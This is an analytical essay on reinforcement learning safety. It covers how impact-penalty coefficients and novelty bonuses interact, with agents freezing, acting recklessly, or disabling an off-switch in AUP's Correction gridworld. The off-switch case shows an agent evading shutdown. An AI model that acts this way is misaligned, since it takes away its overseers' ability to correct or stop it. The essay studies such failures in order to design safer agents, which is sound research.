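Without a bonus, the penalty reduced every network's success to zero. With either bonus, the two strongest networks did about as well under the penalty as they did with a bonus and no penalty (0.53 to 0.63). The network without memory hardly recovered. A bonus can send an agent onto new squares, but the agent still has to remember what it found there. Even without the penalty, E3B cut the memoryless network's success from 0.06 to almost nothing.

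The frozen agents kept moving, quite randomly, among squares they had already learned were safe, because MysteryPath has no action for doing nothing. Over the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero and episodes ran to the full 128 steps. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that none of these agents reached the goal in the 20 million steps.

Ignoring discounting, a policy that reaches the goal in a share p of episodes and falls F times per episode has an average return of p − F/128. The GRU agents trained with E3B averaged 14 falls per episode, and at that rate p has to exceed 0.11 for exploring to score better than staying safe. An untrained agent falls often and almost never succeeds, so the quickest way for it to improve its score is to fall less. The workable-range model predicts this early freeze when an agent's value estimates start near zero.

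An agent can also freeze without a penalty. In another version of the maze, falls went unpunished, but the agent earned 0.1/128 each time it re-entered a familiar square. Collecting this reward forever would be worth at most 0.16 after discounting, far less than reaching the goal. Yet without a novelty bonus, success fell to between 0.01 and 0.07. Adding E3B again raised success, to 0.55 for RetNet and 0.62 for GatedDeltaNet.

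### Does the bonus have to exceed the charge?

Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a novelty bonus can get a stagnant agent moving without exceeding the penalty. NovelD's bonus averaged only 0.0023 per step over training, 0.3 times the penalty for a fall, yet it worked as well as E3B's for the strongest networks. E3B's bonus averaged 0.020, or 2.6 times the penalty, which fits the simplest explanation, that the bonus offsets the penalty for falls, but NovelD's result does not.

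This comparison is misleading, because the bonus is averaged over all steps, whereas the penalty applies only when the agent falls. NovelD also gives a bonus only on first visits, so many steps earn nothing and the rest earn more than the average. If fewer than about 30% of steps earn a bonus, the average bonus on those steps is larger than the penalty for a fall. GatedDeltaNet agents with NovelD fell 6.7 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.052, which an average bonus of 0.0023 per step offsets in 23 steps. Over a whole episode, their bonuses may well have exceeded their penalties, even without counting task reward.

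Malegaonkar and colleagues also use timing to argue that the frozen agents' problem was a lack of successful experience to learn from, which seems right. They report that, for GRU and GatedDeltaNet, penalised agents with a bonus first reached the goal after 337 to 9,376 steps, while those without one never reached it. But these timings don't show that the bonus supplied the missing experience. The learning algorithm collects 8,192 steps before it first updates the policy, and 11 of the 12 first successes came earlier than that. A bonus affects behaviour only through these updates, so those 11 must have been luck. It's odd that no agent without a bonus had the same luck, since both groups start out behaving alike.

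A more modest explanation that fits the results is that the bonus keeps the agent exploring after the first updates, when the penalty would otherwise teach it to stop. The agent then reaches the goal often enough to learn what it is worth, and after that the task reward alone outweighs the falls. If so, the bonus could fade without the agent freezing again, once the agent had learned the task. The experiment didn't test this directly, because β stayed at 0.03 and E3B resets every episode.

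Raising β to make sure the bonus frees the agent is risky. Malegaonkar and colleagues tried E3B with β = 0.1 on the two networks that had gained most from it. After 5 million steps, success was 0.00 for both, compared with about 0.22 at β = 0.03. They ran only one seed per network at the higher value, but the drop is several times the usual variation between seeds. The maze had no penalty in these runs, so the collapse may not carry over to frozen agents. In a separate sweep, RetNet's success rose from 0.30 to 0.48 as β went from 0.003 to 0.03, so β seems to have its own workable range.

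A bonus can also hinder an agent that isn't stuck. When the task reward included 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, the five networks with memory averaged 0.49 without a bonus. E3B lowered this to 0.39. NovelD, whose bonus was much smaller on average, raised it slightly to 0.51.

### Why the charge froze nobody in MemoryS13

Malegaonkar and colleagues tried a corresponding penalty in a second environment, MemoryS13, and no agent froze. The agent must look at an object near its start, such as a key or a ball, then walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. An episode lasts up to 845 steps, and each move lowers the agent's reward by 1/845, including the moves the task requires.

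Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored 0.49 to 0.50 both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but those scores varied widely between seeds.

The study's explanation is that the agent can't avoid the penalty in MemoryS13 because every move is penalised, whereas in MysteryPath it can wander around safe squares without penalty. But according to the study's appendix, MemoryS13 has a "done" action that carries no penalty, and the agent could repeat it.

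The ease of finding the reward may matter more. An agent that goes to the junction and guesses will be right half the time. If the walk takes 20 moves, the total penalty is about 0.02, against an expected reward of 0.5. Even an agent that ignores the first object will soon learn that the reward for moving outweighs the penalty, probably before it learns to stay still. In MysteryPath, by contrast, an agent that guesses at every square almost never reaches the goal. A place to rest without penalty therefore seems necessary for an agent to freeze, but not sufficient.

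### Earlier experiments with action costs

Researchers had seen similar freezes for years in tasks that penalise effort. The best-known example is Continuous Mountain Car, which penalises engine use. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) call its reward "deceptive" in *GEP-PG*, because it pushes the agent towards standing still until the first success.

Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, tested whether a lifelong bonus helps on Mountain Car. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and no bonus quickly learned to do nothing. With a bonus from random network distillation, only some of the five runs solved the task. *PC-MLP* showed that a bonus can fade quickly on Mountain Car, so it may sometimes have run out before the car found the goal. Agarwal and colleagues did not test that explanation, and another of their experiments suggests a different one.

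That experiment used two combination locks, each a chain of H steps. The agent's first action takes it into one of them. At each step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. The correct action carries a penalty of 1/H and a dead end carries none, so getting through a lock incurs a total penalty of 1. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. A run counted as a success if the agent found the larger reward.

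| Length of lock (H) | PPO, no bonus | PPO with lifelong bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

From H = 5 upwards, the agents without a bonus learned to head for a dead end. Those with the bonus overcame this and reached the end of a lock, but about half of them settled on the wrong one. By then their behaviour had become almost deterministic, and they never went back to try the other lock. The lifelong bonus was therefore better at ending paralysis than the success rates suggest, but it failed to keep the agents exploring after they had found a reward. Agarwal and colleagues' own method, which stores earlier policies and rewards the agent for going where those policies rarely went, succeeded in every run.

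More random behaviour does not seem to be enough. In *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020), many ordinary agents on Continuous Mountain Car got stuck applying no force, and neither noisier actions nor a reward for varied behaviour reliably prevented it. The same happens in cartpole swing-up, where a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) describes a version that takes more than a hundred steps of penalised actions, and agents that explored with random noise learned to avoid those actions. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), the penalty was only a thousandth of the force applied, but an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions learned to stay motionless. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so they incur the penalty without getting the pole upright. The frozen agents in MysteryPath were also behaving randomly.

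These agents don't explore in one direction for long enough, and a novelty bonus is only one way to make them do so. The randomised-value method in the 2017 paper did it by training the agent on deliberately perturbed value estimates, and it learned the swing-up with the same network design. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) describes a cartpole agent that learned to keep the cart still. This changed when the researchers added a separate exploration policy, with its own reward for swinging the pole up. Colas and colleagues went further and ran an initial stage that ignored the task reward and its energy cost. The agent tried to produce as many different outcomes as it could, then passed its recorded experience to a standard learning algorithm. This did better than the standard algorithm alone on Continuous Mountain Car.

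In Colas and colleagues' method, the energy penalty doesn't influence the exploration stage, so nothing has to outweigh it. This supports the view that frozen agents mainly need successful experience. Using the method to free an agent frozen by an impact penalty would be risky, because the penalty would have no influence while the agent tried the widest range of actions.

### A bonus and a penalty in one robot hand

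No published experiment appears to combine a lifelong novelty bonus with a true impact penalty. The closest is *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019), a study of a robot hand. It uses "impact" in the physical sense, to mean a sudden increase in the force on the hand's sensors. The penalty is small for gentle contact and rises steeply for harder contact. With the study's settings, it is about 0.12 for an increase of 1 newton in one time step and about 3.9 for an increase of 4 newtons.

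In simulation, the hand had to press a block with a force of at least 5 newtons. With the task reward alone, it learned to do this, but not gently. When Huang and colleagues added the penalty, it learned not to touch anything, because it incurred the penalty before it had ever earned the task reward. The hand still avoided the block after they added a curiosity bonus for reaching states that the agent's model of the world predicted badly.

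A different bonus worked. It rewarded the agent for being surprised by the penalty itself, and the hand learned to press the block by increasing the force gradually. The total reward on contact was then

a × surprise − (1 − a) × penalty

where a is close to 1 for mild contact and close to 0 for hard contact. The agent therefore got back most of the penalty for a gentle touch and almost none of it for a hard one. This does two things at once. It adds curiosity and, in effect, lowers λ for mild contact, so the result can't show how much of the recovery was due to curiosity. It does suggest that what a bonus rewards can matter as much as its size. General curiosity could be satisfied without touching the block, whereas curiosity about the penalty could not.

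The force penalty also misses many side effects. The hand could gently slide a vase off a table and incur almost no penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes a similar point about safe-exploration methods that steer an agent away from getting trapped or damaged. These methods protect the agent's reward but don't discourage the agent from damaging things the reward leaves out.

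Other experiments include only one half of the combination. Turner et al. and Wainwright & Eckersley used impact penalties in SafeLife without a novelty bonus. *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (2023) used random network distillation with a safety module. The module constrains the agent's actions instead of adding a penalty that the bonus could outweigh, so the experiment has no λ to balance against β.

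The missing combination matters because a bonus also makes harmful actions more attractive. In MysteryPath the agent could not break anything, since a fall sent it back to the start and left the path unchanged. Malegaonkar and colleagues measured success but not side effects. If an impact penalty replaced the charge, a bonus large enough to get the agent moving might also make it reckless.

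## Can rescaling the penalty make one coefficient work?

Rescaling can make one λ work across environments with different impact measures, but it can't make one λ suit every stage of training, because a fading bonus changes the reward for one action relative to another.

### The units of λ

λ converts impact into reward, as Lindner and colleagues point out. If impact is a number of broken vases and reward is a number of points, then λ is in points per vase, and a change to either scale changes what a given λ means. Turner and colleagues prove one half of this for AUP: if the designer multiplies the task reward by some number, multiplying λ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

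The other half is more awkward. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 10 multiplies the raw AUP penalty by 10, and the auxiliary rewards can be random, so the size of the raw penalty is largely an accident. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total auxiliary value the agent would have after a no-op:

R(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

In the earlier example, an action that left two auxiliary goals at 10 and 1 instead of 10 and 4 had a raw penalty of 3. Its scaled penalty is 3/14, or about 0.21. If the designer multiplies both auxiliary rewards by 10, the scaled penalty is 30/140, which is the same.

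This scaling only corrects for multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a constant. If the designer instead adds 1 to every auxiliary reward, each value rises by 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 at γ = 0.996, and the scaled penalty for the same action becomes 3/514, or about 0.006. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action. This avoids the problem because the added constant cancels out of both penalties, but the designer then has to decide which action counts as mild.

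The divisor also varies from state to state. The penalty for losing 3 units of auxiliary value is 0.21λ when the agent has 14 units to lose, but 0.75λ when it has only 4.

### Why the agent stops finishing when λ exceeds 1

The division has a useful consequence in tasks where reaching the goal ends the episode. Once the episode is over, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so every Qᵢ(s, a) for the final step is 0. The raw penalty is then Σᵢ |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, which equals the divisor. The scaled penalty is exactly 1, whatever the auxiliary rewards are, and if the goal is worth 1 the final step pays

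1 − λ

The no-op yields 0, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Finishing breaks even at λ = 1 in every such environment, so the designer knows the upper limit of the workable range before training starts.

The result is slightly odd because the penalty counts finishing the job as losing everything the agent could have done next. At λ = 0.67, an agent that does the job perfectly still loses two thirds of its reward on the last step.

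If finishing also earns a novelty bonus of β/√n, the break-even coefficient becomes 1 + β/√n. For β = 4, it starts at 5 and falls towards 1 as n grows. Dividing the penalty standardises it but does not stop the bonus from shrinking.

### What the gridworld sweep found

Turner and colleagues tested the scaled penalty, without a novelty bonus, in five small gridworlds. Each one tempts the agent into a different side effect:

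- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back
- **Interference:** blocking a pallet that is on its way to someone

The task reward was 1. The evaluation also subtracted 2 for the side effect, but the agent did not observe this deduction. The default settings were λ = 0.67, γ = 0.996 and 30 random auxiliary goals, and the sweep varied each of them.

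At the defaults, the AUP learner got the best possible outcome in every gridworld except Correction. A standard learner with no penalty did so only in Offset and Interference. When λ was small, side effects reappeared in Options. When λ was above 1, no agent ended an episode by reaching the goal, as the algebra predicts. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. Lowering γ increased the penalty for ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. So even the scaled penalty changes size when the designer adjusts γ, which seems unrelated to it.

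Changing λ cannot repair the fault seen in Correction. The learner refrained from disabling the off-switch only when λ was above 1, and at those values it had no reason to do anything else either. If the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it one step later is worth 249. The raw penalty is therefore 1 and the scaled penalty about 0.004. A version of AUP that simulated several steps of inaction after each choice did include the shutdown in the comparison, and it left the switch alone at λ = 0.67.

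The results in the other gridworlds are encouraging, but the agent gained little reward from side effects there. If keeping the crate out of the corner takes two extra steps, the delay lowers the discounted value of finishing by about 0.8%, so a weak penalty can be enough to make the agent take the longer route. The sweep is good evidence for the upper end of the workable range, but weaker evidence about the lower end in tasks where harm earns a large reward.

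### Lowering λ from a high start

Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. Turner repeats this advice without "seemingly" in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

A single change to the coefficient can skip the safe range. Lindner and colleagues raise this objection to any fixed step size and add that other common tuning procedures can fail in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein say the difficulty arises because a designer who doesn't know roughly where the right value lies can't know how fast to approach it.

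Lowering λ in proportional steps helps, because a search that divides λ by k each time can't skip a range whose top is more than k times its bottom. But the designer has to know that ratio to choose k. In the earlier example, where the agent learned that the useful action was worth 2 and the harmful one 6, λ had to lie between 1.5 and 2. Halving from 5 gives 2.5 and then 1.25, which misses the range. At 1.25 the harmful action nets 1 and the useful one 0.75, so the first agent to act would choose the harmful action.

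AUP's division gives the designer an upper end for the range of λ to search. For a task that ends at a goal worth 1, the search can start at λ = 1 instead of some arbitrarily large number. The lower end still depends on how much the agent can gain from harm, which the designer may not know.

Lowering λ until the agent acts is also misleading if the novelty bonus is fresh, because the search stops once task value and bonus together exceed the penalty. With β = 4 and a useful action of value 1 and impact 1, a designer who starts at λ = 10 and cuts it by 10% each time would stop at about 4.8. The agent would take the useful action once, then freeze as the bonus fades.

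### A penalty or a hard limit

A designer could do without λ and forbid any plan whose impact exceeds a limit. The analysis behind the buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans compares the two designs, and mostly favours the penalty. Three invented plans show why:

| Plan | Utility | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 1 |
| Thorough | 0.7 | 4 |
| Catastrophic | 1.0 | 10 |

With a hard limit, the agent picks the best plan within the limit. It chooses the careful plan once the limit reaches 1, the thorough plan at 4 and the catastrophe at 10. With a penalty, it chooses the careful plan when λ is between about 0.044 and 0.6, and the catastrophe below that. The range of settings that produce a useful plan therefore spans a factor of 10 under the limit and 13.5 under the penalty. The thorough plan never wins under the penalty because it adds only 0.1 utility for 3 more units of impact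 over the careful plan, which is less utility per unit of impact than the catastrophe adds.

Every plan that is optimal at some λ is also optimal under some impact limit, and the plans appear in the same order as the designer lowers λ or relaxes the limit. So if relaxing the limit produces no catastrophe before a given plan, lowering λ produces none before it either.

The threefold buffer described earlier depends on bounded utility and on the designer's estimates of how far plans differ in impact and utility. If the designer also knows that every reasonable plan has a utility of at least 0.4, the buffer rises to 4.5-fold, because a catastrophe with ten times the impact can then add at most 0.6 of utility.

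Even then, the theorem gives only a ratio, so the unit problem returns. A designer who starts at λ = 1 cannot be sure that this value is safe. One suggestion is to start by allowing only as much impact as a trivial act, such as making a single paperclip.

Bounded utility matters most when there is a novelty bonus. If the catastrophe had a utility of 100 instead of 1, the agent would choose it at any λ below 10, so lowering λ would lead to catastrophe long before it made the careful plan worthwhile. The hard limit would still block the catastrophe. A novelty bonus added to the utility has the same effect on a smaller scale, since it can outweigh a penalty but can't override a limit. In the earlier example with β = 4, the useful action had an impact of 1 and the harmful one had an impact of 4, so any limit from 1 up to just under 4 permits the useful action and blocks the harmful one at every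 stage of training.

That advantage depends on the agent knowing an action's impact before trying it, which a learning agent often doesn't. A limit on single actions also allows a long series of small harms, and below the limit the agent has no reason to be careful. The designs are related, since in optimisation terms λ can serve as the multiplier that enforces a limit.

### Nonlinear penalties

Another option is to keep the penalty but make it grow faster than impact does. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several such transformations. Two of them treat penalties as follows:

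| Original penalty | Squared | Exponential (eˣ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 25 | 147 |

Squaring nearly erases small penalties and enlarges big ones. The exponential leaves small penalties almost unchanged and makes large ones enormous.

Either can widen the range of workable λ enough for one value to keep working as the bonus fades. In the same example, where the useful action has a task value of 1 and the harmful one 1.2, a fixed λ works throughout if it permits the useful action when familiar and blocks the harmful one when new. With an ordinary penalty, such a λ exists only if (1.2 + β)/4 < 1, or β < 2.8, which is why no λ worked at every stage when β = 4. With a squared penalty, the condition becomes (1.2 + β)/16 < 1, or β < 14.8. At β = 4 and λ = 0.5, the useful action then has a net value of at least 0.5, while the harmful action earns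 at most 5.2 and incurs a penalty of 8.

In these units, the exponential does better still and works for any β up to about 30. But if the designer measures the same impacts as 0.1 and 0.4, the exponential is nearly a straight line over that range, and the limit on β drops to about 3.5. Squaring avoids this problem because the ratio between two squared impacts is the same in any unit, though the designer still has to adjust λ.

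Squaring has a different weakness, which is that an agent can reduce its total penalty by doing damage gradually. One action with an impact of 4 incurs a penalty of 16, but four actions with an impact of 1 each incur only 4 in total. Smith and colleagues reduce this incentive by transforming the total penalty the agent expects from now on instead of each step's penalty.

Their experiments had a task reward and a penalty, with no novelty bonus. In each of four gridworlds, they multiplied either the task reward or the penalty by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. The table gives some results for a crate-pushing gridworld similar to Options. The scores combine task performance with side effects, averaged over 5,000 training episodes. The method in the middle column uses the exponential for losses and a logarithm for gains. The last column shows a priority rule, under which the agent first brings its penalty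 within a threshold and then maximises task reward.

| Change of scale | Squared penalty | Exponential losses, logarithmic gains | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15.4 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Task reward × 100 | −15.2 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Penalty × 0.1 | −15.2 | −14.4 | −15.2 |
| Penalty × 10 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Penalty × 100 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 10.7 |

In the middle method, the logarithm makes it hard for a larger task reward to outweigh the impact penalty. Multiplying a large gain by 100 adds only about 4.6 to its logarithm, so a hundredfold increase in task reward made almost no difference. The middle method was also the most reliable across the four gridworlds when the task reward changed.

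None of the methods worked when the penalty was scaled down. The squared penalty failed even at the original scale but worked when the penalty was 10 times larger, which is consistent with squaring making small values negligible. Smith and colleagues designed their transformations for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, and they suggest first rescaling each objective to a standard size. The choice of units therefore matters more for a nonlinear penalty than for a linear one.

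They also report that the methods performed about equally after training. The differences in the table mostly reflect harm during training, when a lifelong novelty bonus is most dangerous.

### Putting the penalty first

The priority rule is a lexicographic method, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithms converge to policies that maximise the second reward among those that maximise the first. They use these algorithms to impose safety constraints.

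A strict ordering of task and impact works badly. If minimising impact comes first, the agent nearly always chooses the no-op, which has zero impact, so it is paralysed at every stage. If the task comes first, the agent accepts any amount of harm for a slightly higher reward. A threshold on impact avoids both problems and, like a hard limit, prevents a novelty bonus in the second tier from outweighing the first.

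However, the threshold is also measured in units of impact. This may be why the priority rule failed when Smith and colleagues shrank the penalty tenfold, since a harmful action could then fall within a threshold set for larger penalties. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, add that earlier methods of this kind were heuristics without guarantees and could fail to reach the goal at all.

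Priority rules and steep penalties can also bring back paralysis as the number of objectives grows. Smith and colleagues describe an agent with so many objectives that every available action looks bad for at least one of them. If the agent judges each action by its worst score, it will do nothing. They suggest that the agent ask a human when it has no other usable plan and the nonlinear rule rules out an action that would have been acceptable under a simple sum.

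### Does dividing the bonus cancel its fade?

Designers can also rescale the novelty bonus, and most already do. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared eight bonuses in Super Mario Bros without task reward and in a maze with sparse task reward, with no impact penalty in either. Almost every bonus needed some form of normalisation, and without it the agents failed to explore.

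Burda and colleagues normalise random network distillation by dividing the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns (the discounted sums of bonuses), because the size of the prediction error varies between environments and over time. This division can cancel the fade only if the divisor shrinks along with the bonus, which depends on how much history the running estimate covers.

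Suppose an agent keeps using one action, whose bonus is 1/√n, and for simplicity the divisor is the standard deviation of all the bonuses received since training began.

| Uses so far | Original bonus | Bonus after division | Untried action's bonus after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.52 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 310 |

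Between the hundredth use and the millionth, the original bonus falls 100-fold, while the divided bonus falls only about 2.5-fold. Division slows the fade but doesn't cancel it, because the large early bonuses stay in the history and keep the divisor from shrinking as fast as the bonus. If the original bonus fades exponentially, the divisor shrinks much more slowly than the bonus, and dividing by it does little to slow the fade.

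Burda and colleagues give no window for their estimate, but they report that the bonus disappears over time. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of the method's two serious drawbacks.

Normalising the bonus with a short memory instead removes the fade, as long as the bonus doesn't shrink too quickly for the moving estimate to follow. *DEIR* (2023) subtracts a moving average from the bonus and divides by a moving standard deviation, keeping 90% of the old estimate after each batch of experience. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) does much the same with a decay of 0.99. Recent bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do later bonuses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 if the moving estimate has kept up. With 90% retention, the divisor can't drop by more than 10% per batch, so it lags behind a faster fade.

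The agent now receives a bonus for states more novel than its recent average and loses reward in familiar ones, however long it has trained. This should make paralysis less likely, because staying put keeps the agent in familiar states. But the pressure towards novelty never ends, so the agent no longer becomes safer late in training, as it did when the bonus faded.

The last column of the table is more worrying. The agent hasn't used up the bonus for an untried action, so dividing that bonus by a shrinking number makes it grow. Take λ = 0.9 and β = 0.2 in the running example, where the harmful action incurs a penalty of 3.6. Without division, that action earns at most 1.4, so the agent never takes it. With division, it would earn 2.7 after 100 uses of the useful action and 4.5 after 1,000, which exceeds the penalty. The agent therefore becomes reckless partway through training, although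 neither coefficient has changed.

A real agent meets many new states, which would keep the divisor larger than in this example. A prediction-error bonus may also fall for unvisited states that resemble visited ones. Still, Burda and colleagues don't clip the bonus, so nothing in the method caps this growth. They also describe behaviour that looks similar. Once their agents had collected all the task reward they knew how to get reliably, they often began interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. These agents had no impact penalty, and we can't tell from their behaviour how much the division contributed.

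Normalising the bonus can also change the scale of the task reward. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) divides the bonus by its running standard deviation, then scales the task reward in proportion to the running average of the result. This worked best of the procedures tested in the paper, but the agents had no impact penalty. If a penalty with a fixed λ were added and the average normalised bonus then fell by half, the task reward would also halve, and the penalty would double relative to both.

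Such details are easy to overlook because they are software settings. For example, the random-network-distillation component of the machine-learning library PyTorch makes it optional to divide the bonus by its running standard deviation. Two designers could use the same method, β and λ, but get bonuses that fade at different speeds if only one turns this setting on.

Turner and colleagues' result about units also shows why rescaling can't solve the timing problem. If every reward doubles, doubling λ restores the balance. But a fading bonus doesn't multiply every reward by the same number. In the example with β = 4, the useful action's reward falls from 5 towards 1 as the agent repeats it, while the untried harmful action's reward stays at 5.2, so no common factor can reverse the change.

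## Should the coefficients follow a schedule?

A schedule can keep λ inside its workable range as that range moves, but the designer has to know which way the range will move. Researchers who used impact penalties in SafeLife raised λ during training, which suits an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its task. If a large novelty bonus is fading, λ should fall instead.

### Raising the penalty

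Wainwright and Eckersley slowly raised λ to its maximum as they trained SafeLife's baseline agents in 2019. They also made the task easier at first by letting agents leave a level without achieving anything. From step 500,000, or 1,000,000 for pattern-building tasks, agents had to complete a growing share of the level, which eventually reached 30%.

Turner and colleagues followed a longer sequence when they trained AUP agents in SafeLife:

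| Steps | What the agent did | λ |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | Acted at random to collect observations | No penalty |
| Next 1 million | Learned the auxiliary values | No penalty |
| Last 3.9 million | Learned the task | Rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 |

Neither study used a novelty bonus, but the AUP agents' training included an entropy term, which encourages varied actions whether or not they lead to new states.

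Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to learn the task first and then find ways to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. They warn that if the penalty for side effects becomes too large, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids it by doing nothing. On the simplest task, the AUP agent matched an unpenalised agent's reward at about step 2.5 million, when λ was just over a third of its final value.

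They didn't compare this schedule with a constant λ, so we can't tell how much it helped. Their test of different final values doesn't isolate the schedule's effect, because a higher final value also meant a faster rise. With a final λ of 5, the coefficient passed 0.1 after fewer than 80,000 steps of task training, instead of 3.9 million. The agents that stopped moving may have done so because λ was too high or because it rose too quickly.

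Robotics offers a better test, although the penalties there are for effort and rough movement, not impact. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that could learn to stand still because standing still reduced several penalties at once. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 during training.

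Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, compared a similar schedule with full penalties from the start. Their reward was

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

where the behaviour reward favoured things like smooth, low-effort movement. The ratio w/(1 − w) does the job of λ. Agents trained with w = 0 until they had learned the task, and w then rose to its target. In four robot-arm tasks with a target of 0.25, equivalent to a λ of 1/3, the schedule raised average success from 62.1% to 97.6%. At a target of 0.75, equivalent to a λ of 3, success was close to zero with or without the schedule.

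Starting low therefore helped when the final coefficient was workable for a trained agent but too high for one early in training, but it couldn't make up for a final coefficient that was too high even for a trained agent. Freitag and colleagues also cite earlier work on autonomous trucks in which a three-stage reward schedule was largely ineffective.

An impact penalty may also be harder to add late than a penalty for jerky movement. A robot arm can usually smooth out a movement it already knows, but avoiding a vase may require a route the agent has never tried. In the earlier case, the harmful action is worth 6 and has an impact of 4, while the useful action is worth 2 and has an impact of 1. Suppose now that the agent has never tried the useful action and estimates its value at 0. When λ reaches 1.8, the penalty on the harmful action is 7.2, so the agent gives it up. If the useful action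 still carries a bonus of 4, the agent will try it and discover what it's worth. If the designer has already removed the bonus, the agent does nothing. Some bonus should therefore remain until λ has finished rising.

The drawback of learning the task first is harm during training. Turner and colleagues' agents spent their first 1.1 million steps, or 22% of the total, with no penalty. λ averaged only about 0.04 over all five million steps. They acknowledge that AUP agents can still make damaging mistakes during training.

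A rising λ can leave harm profitable for longer in a task where the harmful action earns a large reward. With task values of 2 and 6, λ has to end up between 1.5 and 2. If it rises steadily from 0 to 1.8, the harmful action yields a net gain for the first 83% of the rise, provided the agent already knows that action's value. A faster rise would shorten this period but might paralyse an agent that hasn't learned the task.

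Freitag and colleagues store the task reward and behaviour reward separately, so they can recalculate the total for old experiences whenever w changes. An agent with an impact penalty could likewise store each action's impact separately from its task reward. When λ rose, it could then learn from vases it had already broken without breaking more. This only works with algorithms that can learn from old data, which rules out PPO, the algorithm used in both SafeLife studies.

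### Lowering the penalty as the bonus fades

With a large lifelong bonus, the simplest schedule makes λ proportional to the current bonus, plus a floor. Return to the example with β = 4, where the useful action has a task value of 1 and an impact of 1, and the harmful action has a task value of 1.2 and an impact of 4. If b is the current bonus, one suitable schedule is

λ = 0.5 + 0.5b

| Times the agent has used each action, including this one | Bonus b | Workable range | λ |
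|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 to 5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.55 to 2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Very many | Almost 0 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.5 |

The coefficient stays inside the range throughout. Substituting it into the net reward shows why:

v + b − (0.5 + 0.5b)d = v − 0.5d + b(1 − 0.5d)

The result is the same as a fixed λ of 0.5 with a bonus that depends on impact. The useful action keeps half its bonus. The harmful action's bonus is multiplied by −1, so novelty now makes the vase less attractive.

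The table assumes that both actions are equally familiar, which won't stay true if the schedule works. The agent uses the useful action and leaves the vase alone, so the bonus for smashing it remains at 4. If the designer calculates b from the bonuses the agent has recently received, λ falls to about 1.26 by the seventh use of the useful action. Smashing the vase would then earn 5.2 and incur a penalty of about 5.0, so the agent smashes it. A fixed λ of 2 would have protected the vase, although it would eventually have paralysed the agent.

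A higher floor and a steeper slope only delay the problem. As calculated earlier, by the 178th use of the useful action, no single λ can both allow that action and deter the first smash.

The designer could instead calculate λ for each action from that action's own bonus. The untried harmful action would then keep a λ of 2.5 and a net loss of 4.8, however familiar everything else became. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) make a similar argument about β in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. They give each state its own bonus coefficient, because an agent that has explored one region thoroughly but not another needs a stronger incentive only in the second. No published experiment appears to do this with λ.

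It would have drawbacks. An agent that can't predict an action's impact would still have to smash one vase to learn about the penalty. The penalty would also exceed the bonus for any new action with an impact above 2, even one the designer wanted. Breaking eggs for the first omelette might be such an action.

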